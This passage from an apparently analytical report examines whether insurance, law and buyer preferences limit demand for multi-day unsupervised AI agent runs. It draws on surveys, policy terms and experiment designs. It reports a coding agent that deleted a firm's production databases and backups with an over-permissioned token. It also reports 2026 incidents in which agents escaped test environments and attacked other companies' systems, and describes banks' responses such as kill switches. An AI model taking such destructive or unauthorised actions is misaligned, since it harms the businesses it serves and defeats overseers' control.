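Insurance could permit longer unsupervised runs by moving some of this risk away from the buyer, but the effect depends on the policy's conditions, which may require human checks. If an insurer covered all but the first €5,000 of the €100,000 bad order described earlier, and one order in 100 were bad, a check costing €50 would save the company only €45 per order, so the company would stop checking. The insurer, however, would expect to pay out €950 per order without the check and €95 with it, so it would insist on the check or charge a much higher premium.

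Until recently, most policies didn't mention AI, and a company could hope that its ordinary cover applied. Insurers are now removing this "silent" coverage from some kinds of policy. National Law Review's *The New AI Coverage Fight* describes standard clauses that exclude harm caused by generative AI from general liability policies, which cover claims such as injury, property damage and defamation. US insurers have been able to use these clauses since January 2026. *The coverage gap*, from aicentral, reports that three large insurers have asked regulators for permission to use broader exclusions. W. R. Berkley's version would bar claims linked to "any actual or alleged use" of AI. AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusions immediately.

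Insurers of losses from hacking and system failures, by contrast, have mostly been clarifying how existing policies apply to AI rather than excluding it, according to Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026), which is based partly on interviews with executives at major companies. Hinton (2026), in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading*, reports Erin Kenneally's view that insurers are removing AI from policies faster than they are adding it. Both can be true because insurers can exclude AI from one kind of policy and include it in another. Kenneally has a commercial interest in the issue, as her company aims to supply the evidence insurers need to price AI risks.

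Even a policy that covers AI may not cover an agent that misuses access its owner gave it. Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026) describes a coding agent that deleted a software company's production databases and backups in nine seconds. The latest surviving copy was three months old. Cyber policies usually assume an intruder, but this agent used a valid access token with too many permissions. The article argues that companies may lose cover as they give agents more autonomy. It also warns about low limits on AI claims, such as $500,000 within a policy that otherwise pays up to $5 million.

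Limiting how long the agent could run would not have prevented the deletion, so an insurer that understood the risk would ask about permissions and backups before run length.

Some insurers now sell policies for AI. Newsmax's *Who Covers AI Business Blunders?* (2026) reports that Armilla, a specialist insurer, tests a customer's AI models and examines its risk management before offering cover. Armilla won't insure anything related to medical diagnosis or mental health applications. A property firm that wanted to insure its agent as a regular employee had to buy a special policy instead. Such policies suggest that some firms want to delegate work that their old policies might not cover, but they are weak evidence of demand for long-running agents, since a customer-service bot that answers in seconds may need one too.

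### A three-day purchase

Suppose a pump manufacturer in Austria gives an agent 72 hours, starting Monday morning, to buy 800 bearings at about €100 each. The agent spends much of that time waiting for suppliers to reply. The table assumes that the manufacturer requires a manager to approve orders above €20,000, and that its insurer has made this a condition of cover.

| Step | Does the law require a person? | Does a contract or insurance policy? |
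|---|---|---|
| Check stock and write the specification | No | No |
| Ask suppliers for quotes | No | No |
| Compare prices and delivery dates | No | No |
| Check the suppliers' credit | Not for companies, but possibly for a sole trader | No |
| Place the €80,000 order | No | Yes, under the insurance policy |
| Pay a deposit | Sometimes, to authenticate the payment | Perhaps, under the bank's terms |
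| Arrange delivery and file the records | No | No |

Ordinary industrial purchasing isn't among the AI Act's high-risk uses, so Article 14 wouldn't apply to most of this run even after 2027. The agent can email suppliers without anyone reading the messages first. It may have to tell them that it is an AI, because the July amendment didn't postpone the transparency duty for systems that deal directly with people, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS. A sentence in the email would meet that duty without involving an employee.

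If one of the suppliers is a sole trader, the agent's credit check assesses an individual, and a rejection based on it could count as a significant automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR. From December 2027, the AI Act's oversight duties could apply as well. The manufacturer could have an employee review that rejection while the agent continues to compare the other quotes. This might take 20 minutes and needn't delay the order.

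EU payment rules normally require the payer to authenticate an electronic payment, but they exempt some secure corporate payment systems. The manufacturer may therefore need an employee to confirm the deposit, or it may be able to authorise the whole system in advance.

The longest delay in this example comes from the insurance condition. If the agent is ready to order at seven on Tuesday evening and the manager sees the request at eight the next morning, the agent waits 13 hours for a check that no law requires. The manufacturer could ask the insurer to accept an automatic check of the quantity and price instead. An insurer might agree if it had good evidence that such checks work, but few insurers have much experience with claims involving agents.

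Suppose the manufacturer drops the manager's approval and the agent orders 8,000 bearings instead of 800. The supplier would normally be entitled to treat this as the manufacturer's own order and bill it about €800,000, unless the mistake was so obvious that the supplier should have asked. The Product Liability Directive wouldn't help, because this is a business loss, and the agent's vendor might owe no more than a year's fees. According to Newsmax, some insurers will cover an AI that mistakenly orders too much stock. A manufacturer without such a policy has a strong reason to keep the manager's approval, even though the law doesn't require it.

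### After the 2026 incidents

In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their agents had escaped test environments and attacked other companies' systems without direct human instructions. Buyers responded by restricting agents they already used. Hindustan Times' *US banks tighten AI agent controls after OpenAI and Hugging Face incidents* reports that several large and mid-sized US banks set up teams to study how the agents had got around restrictions and whether the banks' own systems had similar weaknesses.

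These banks are now separating their internal agents from critical systems, keeping passwords and activity records out of the agents' reach, and reviewing "kill switches" that would disconnect a faulty agent. They also need to record which systems an agent used, what it did and whether a person approved it. One unnamed source said that banks are limiting how long agents can keep working, and another said that they are limiting how much work an agent can do. The report doesn't give either limit, so the time limit could be ten minutes or ten hours.

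If the account is right, it is the most direct evidence in this section that fear of agents overreaching has shortened their runs. But the banks still use agents. They are testing backup procedures for loan processing, fraud detection and financial-crime reviews in case they have to shut an agent down, which suggests that agents already do some of this work. One source said the incidents had made banks more hesitant to adopt the newest models. A bank that keeps its old agents on a tighter schedule and delays buying the next model still uses automation, but its demand for autonomy has fallen.

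In October, the banks JPMorgan Chase, Citigroup and Charles Schwab also said they would not let outside agents log in to customers' accounts or move money. The incidents seem to have mattered less here. The immediate trigger, in the National Law Review's view, was the launch of Muse, Meta's personal assistant. One reason for the restrictions was security, since a bank's systems can't distinguish an agent from a customer who logs in with the same password. Another was the risk of losing deposits. An always-on agent could move idle cash from a checking account that pays about 0.1% to something that pays 3.3% or more, which could cost banks $47 billion a year by one estimate.

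Schwab says it blocks 10 to 20 attempts a week by agents to move customers' money, so some customers apparently want this. That is a tiny number for one of the largest American brokers, but Muse had been available for only a few weeks, and people who know that a service is blocked may not try it. Moving cash between accounts also takes an agent only seconds, so even strong demand for this wouldn't be demand for long runs.

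The legal rules described above weren't responses to these incidents. California's law on dismissals is a narrower version of a bill that the governor vetoed in 2025, and the EU's July amendment delayed oversight duties. But insurers have begun to react. Claims Journal reports that some are discussing excluding losses that one AI model causes at many companies at once, and losses from an agent that works as designed but makes an expensive decision.

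### Whether law holds back demand

In Anthropic's interviews, companies that use Claude mentioned regulation as an obstacle only four times, compared with 49 mentions of the volume of output to review. The low count is plausible because the AI Act's oversight duties and California's law on dismissals don't apply yet, and the rules that do apply mostly concern decisions about individuals. In the best-documented multi-day runs, agents translate or write software, and no rule discussed here would have required a person to approve Bun's new code.

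Yet the count probably understates the effect of liability, because companies affected by it may not mention regulation. A law firm may have a partner check every AI-drafted contract because it could be sued over a mistake, but in an interview it would probably cite the need for expert checks. An agency whose client insists on approving each advertisement may say the client is cautious, even if the client's insurer imposed the condition.

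Rules that require human oversight therefore seem to explain little of the low use of multi-day agents so far, at least in software. Liability may explain more, but its effect is hard to separate from distrust of the agents, because a company that expects few mistakes has little liability to fear. Insurance could help test whether the cost of mistakes is holding companies back. If it is, companies should remove checkpoints soon after they get good cover for their agents' mistakes, provided their insurers allow it. If they keep the checkpoints, they are more likely to want control for its own sake, or to fear problems that insurance can't fix, such as an angry customer or three months of missing records.

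## Whether low use means low demand

Multi-day unsupervised runs may be rare because buyers don't want them. Their jobs may be too small, or they may like to direct the work as it happens. Or buyers may want such runs but be waiting for fewer errors, a lower price or a change in the law, or may not yet be used to giving up control. Both explanations can apply to the same buyer. An engineer might gladly hand over a database migration but want to design the next product herself.

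### The deployment overhang

Anthropic uses the term "deployment overhang" for the gap between the autonomy models can handle and the autonomy users grant them. It infers this gap from two measurements. The longest turns in Claude Code grew smoothly between model releases, as if users were catching up with abilities the models already had. Among Anthropic's own staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session.

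Anthropic also compares its logs with METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 has a 50% horizon of nearly five hours. Only one turn in 1,000 lasted longer than about 42 minutes, a seventh of that horizon, but most of the apparent gap comes from the units. The horizon measures how long a person would take to do the task, while the 42 minutes is how long the agent worked. An agent five times as fast as a person would finish a task at the horizon in 58 minutes. At that speed, METR's 95% confidence interval for this model, 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, becomes 22 minutes to about four hours of agent time, a range that includes 42 minutes. Anthropic warns that the two figures aren't directly comparable, though it still concludes that practice lags behind ability. The median turn is far shorter than 42 minutes, probably because most jobs are small.

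The figures from Anthropic's staff have a different weakness, because the models improved during those months and the staff may have granted more autonomy only as Claude became able to use it. Fewer interventions don't necessarily mean less human work either, because METR expects better agents to fail in more complicated ways. If each intervention took 64% longer in December than in August, the staff spent as much time intervening as before.

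The smooth growth of the longest turns is better evidence. If people gave the same model longer jobs in its third month than in its first, they had probably been holding back, or hadn't yet found the right jobs. But product improvements and holiday projects could explain some of the growth.

A direct test would look for human checks that changed nothing. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 203 users of coding agents, suggests there are many. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of action, such as running a command, without looking closely. Developers probably give some of these approvals because the software prompts for them, and might not miss them.

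An overhang also differs from latent demand. Epoch AI's *Where is my ten minute AGI* asks why people still write their own emails if AI can do hour-long tasks half the time. Its explanation is mainly that AI's abilities are still too limited, and only partly that people underuse them. If that is right, latent demand could be large with hardly any overhang, because buyers would be waiting for agents that don't exist yet. *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* emphasizes trust more, and argues that another autonomy record probably won't persuade American companies by itself. On that view, there is both an overhang and latent demand.

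### What people say they would hand over

Researchers can ask people whether they would want an agent that worked. *Future of Work with AI Agents* (Shao, Zope and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,500 American workers about computer tasks from their own occupations. On a scale from 1 (not at all) to 5 (entirely), workers rated how much they would want an AI system to do each task if it could do it completely. Before answering, they considered how much they enjoyed the task and whether automation might cost them their job. The average rating was above 3 for 46.1% of the 844 tasks. Most of those who wanted automation said it would free their time for more valuable work.

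The question assumes a capable agent, so the answers are evidence of latent demand, though that demand is lukewarm. The average rating reached 4 ("a lot") for only about 7% of tasks. Shao and colleagues also found that the ten occupations that most wanted automation accounted for 1.26% of use of Claude's chat product, and they argue that usage logs miss needs like these. They may be right, but the share would also be low if those occupations employed few people and programmers used Claude heavily.

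The same survey introduced the Human Agency Scale, which runs from H1 (the agent handles the task alone) to H5 (the agent can't function without continuous human involvement). H3, an equal partnership, was the workers' most common choice in 47 of the 104 occupations. AI experts rated how much human involvement each task required with existing technology. Workers chose more involvement than the experts did for 47.5% of tasks, the same level for 26.9%, and less for the remaining 25.6%.

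The 47.5% may reflect distrust of AI rather than a desire for control that would persist with better agents. The question asked how much collaboration would be "needed to complete this task effectively", so a worker who distrusts AI would choose a high level even for a task she wants to be rid of, and one who overrates AI would choose a low level. Distrust was common among the 28% of workers who voiced fears or other negative feelings about AI. Of these, 45% doubted its accuracy or reliability, while about 16% said it lacked human qualities.

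None of these questions specified how long the agent would work. One task, compiling a list of a company's products, might take an agent a few minutes. Ghia, Ranjit and colleagues (2026), in *Will AI Agents Free Us From Meaningless Work?*, put similar questions to 202 workers and found that the workers most wanted to delegate tasks they considered pointless. The workers also thought these tasks needed less human involvement, and wanted fast, simple agents for them. Processing loan applications was among the tasks that scored high on pointlessness, and a bank that automated it would buy thousands of short unsupervised runs.

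Consumers seem to want a good deal of help but seldom complete delegation. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) showed 289 American adults nine tasks each, from booking travel to coping with distress, and asked how much they wanted an AI to do. The question assumed that the AI could do the whole task, but respondents wanted it to do so in only 15% of answers, "a lot" in 26% and nothing in 16%. Trust in the agent was strongly associated with wanting more automation, so many respondents may not have accepted that assumption.

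Respondents said they would pay little. The median was $10 for a single use and $5 a month, and about 30% of answers were zero. At the roughly $3.70 per agent-hour that Carlini's compiler project cost, $10 buys less than three hours. People who trusted the agent more were more likely to say they would pay something, but among those who would pay, trust didn't predict how much. Respondents would pay the most for help at work, a median of $15, but only 11% wanted the AI to do everything there.

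### Hopes, conditions and inexperience

The Anthropic Economic Index Survey, launched in April 2026, links people's answers to how they used Claude. Anthropic analysed about 9,700 respondents and up to 20 sessions from each. Over a third expected AI to be able to do most or nearly all of their work tasks on its own within a year. Those who used Claude in the most automated way expected AI to be able to do a larger share of their tasks than other respondents did. They were also more optimistic about AI's effect on their pay, job security and sense of meaning at work.

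That could be because people come to want delegation once they have tried it, or equally because enthusiasts delegate more from the start. Anthropic found much the same relationship after allowing for how long people had used Claude, but length of use is only a rough measure of enthusiasm. The sample also leans towards likely buyers. About 30% of respondents worked in computing or mathematics, compared with 4% of American employees, and the analysis left out people with fewer than five sessions.

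When the survey asked what people hoped an economy shaped by AI would look like in ten years, the most common theme was working with AI on things that still felt meaningful. Over half of respondents mentioned some version of this, and just over half hoped AI would take over the tedious parts of their jobs, so some must have wanted both. Someone can consistently want an agent to reconcile the accounts overnight and a colleague to discuss next year's budget with. The hopes for collaboration count against demand for agents that take over whole projects, but hardly against demand for agents that do tedious work unsupervised.

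Some reasons for keeping control, such as enjoying the work, would remain even if agents were perfect. In *You Shall Not Pass!*, Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues (2026) asked 448 Microsoft developers where they wanted AI to play the biggest role over the next one to three years, and what they didn't want it to handle. Most accepted AI producing work under their oversight. They were less willing to let AI make decisions in tasks they identified with and enjoyed, and more willing when the work was mentally demanding.

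Other reasons for low use look easier to remove. Wu and colleagues asked developers what would make them grant agents more autonomy. Developers wanted reliability, but more than half of the answers also called for firm limits on agents, visible actions or mistakes that people can undo. A vendor could supply much of this second group without a better model. The amount of autonomy also varied more between developers than between activities, which suggests that habit, temperament or an employer's rules matter a lot.

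All these answers are least reliable when they concern something people have never used. Few respondents can have left an agent to work alone for two days, and experience with chatbots is a poor substitute. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026) studied students who had all used ChatGPT but had little or no experience of tools that act for them. It stresses that they had rarely had to decide whether to trust a system that can send emails and run commands by itself. *From Tool to Agent* (2026) similarly notes that workers' stated preferences don't show what happens after an employer has deployed a system and someone has to take responsibility for it. Inexperience could bias the answers in either direction. People may fear a loss of control that wouldn't bother them in practice, or they may imagine a flawless agent and not expect to spend so long reading what it wrote.

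### Separating the two readings

Economists usually separate latent from revealed demand by changing one obstacle and watching what people buy. The change has to be outside the customer's control, because customers who choose to start using an agent may already have had more work for it than those who don't.

Price cuts are one such change. *The Role of AI in Online Reviews* (2026) treats OpenAI's price cuts and cheaper models of 2023 and 2024 as supply shocks, an approach that could also work for agents. If token prices halved overnight and day-long runs tripled while short ones barely grew, that would mean cost had been limiting long runs. The closest existing evidence is *State of AI* (2026), which covers 100 trillion tokens sent through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models. It concludes that overall demand responds little to price, although hobbyists and automated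 software pipelines switch readily to cheaper models. But it also reports that total consumption soared as efficient models became cheaper, which is hard to reconcile with the first claim unless something else changed too. It counts tokens rather than runs, so it doesn't show how price affects long runs in particular.

Removing a limit works the same way. When Anthropic dropped the five-hour limit for verified Ultra subscribers, those who kept the limit became a comparison group. If runs longer than five hours became more common only among the verified subscribers, the limit had been suppressing them. Subscribers who chose to verify may have wanted long runs more than others did, so the comparison should use the change in each group's rate of long runs, not the rate itself. Anthropic has the necessary data but doesn't appear to have published the result.

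A third method is to ask people the most they would pay and hold them to their answer. Suppose a buyer states her maximum price for an unsupervised run, and a computer then draws a price at random. If the drawn price is at or below her maximum, she buys at the drawn price. Otherwise she gets nothing. She does best by stating what the run is worth to her. If it is worth $300, she may have to pay $350 if she says $400, or miss a chance to buy at $250 if she says $200. The consumers who told Wheeler and colleagues what they would pay were not held to their answers, and one of them said $200,000.

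No published study appears to have applied any of these methods to multi-day agents. The nearest research measures other things. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (2026) compares software projects before and after they adopted coding agents to measure the effect on the software. In *Code with Me or for Me?* (2025), Chen, Talwalkar and colleagues gave a more autonomous agent to developers who regularly used a coding assistant. The agent reduced the effort of finishing tasks, though the developers didn't always understand what it was doing. The study didn't measure what they would have paid to keep it.

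A suitable experiment might recruit 400 companies, each with a real software job that would take an agent at least 24 hours. After the companies submit their jobs, a lottery gives half of them a guarantee that the seller will refund the price and pay for the repair if the delivered program fails. Holding the lottery after submission prevents companies with the guarantee from sending in their riskiest work. A second lottery gives half of each group a month of free unsupervised runs, to test the effect of habit. Every company then chooses between a run with a daily checkpoint and an unsupervised run at the same price, and uses the random-price method to say what it would pay to switch.

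| Result | If buyers don't want long unsupervised runs | If something is holding buyers back |
|---|---|---|
| Choice without the guarantee | Most keep the checkpoints | Most keep the checkpoints |
| Effect of the guarantee | Little change | Many more drop the checkpoints |
| Payments to switch | Mostly to get checkpoints back | Mostly to remove them, especially with the guarantee |
| Effect of the free month | Little change | More drop the checkpoints, if habit was the obstacle |

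The first row shows the situation today, which is the same under both readings. If the share choosing unsupervised runs rose from 20% to 35% with the guarantee, the difference would be unlikely to be due to chance in groups of 200. Finding no difference would be harder to interpret, because a refund doesn't compensate a company for a leaked customer list or an angry client.

### When a week's work takes an hour

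Better models could also make multi-day runs rarer even as people delegate more. Suppose the largest job a company wants to hand over would take a person 200 hours. An agent five times as fast would run for 40 hours, but one 50 times as fast would finish the same job in four. Anthropic notes that faster models and agents that divide work among themselves tend to shorten turns, and that one setting made Opus 4.6 produce output 2.5 times as fast with no change in the model.

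An agent working at 40 times human speed finishes a 40-hour working week in an hour. It would run for a whole day only on a job that would take a person 960 hours, or 24 working weeks. Few companies have many jobs of that size that they can specify in advance, although cheap agents may lead them to attempt more, as happened with the translation of Bun.

Some runs would stay long because part of the work can't go faster. A job that includes 12 hours of automated tests takes at least 12 hours with any model, and a job that needs a supplier's answer can't finish until the supplier replies. In those runs the agent mostly waits, much as always-on products do.

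The length of the tasks people delegate between reviews is therefore a better measure of demand than the hours the agent runs. By that measure, demand may already be growing, since a much larger share of individual Codex users requested jobs that would take a person over eight hours in May 2026 than in December 2025. A faster agent also makes it easier to review work only at the end, because a buyer who gets a week's work back within an hour can inspect it and order a second attempt the same morning. But the buyer still has to read a week's work, however fast the agent is.
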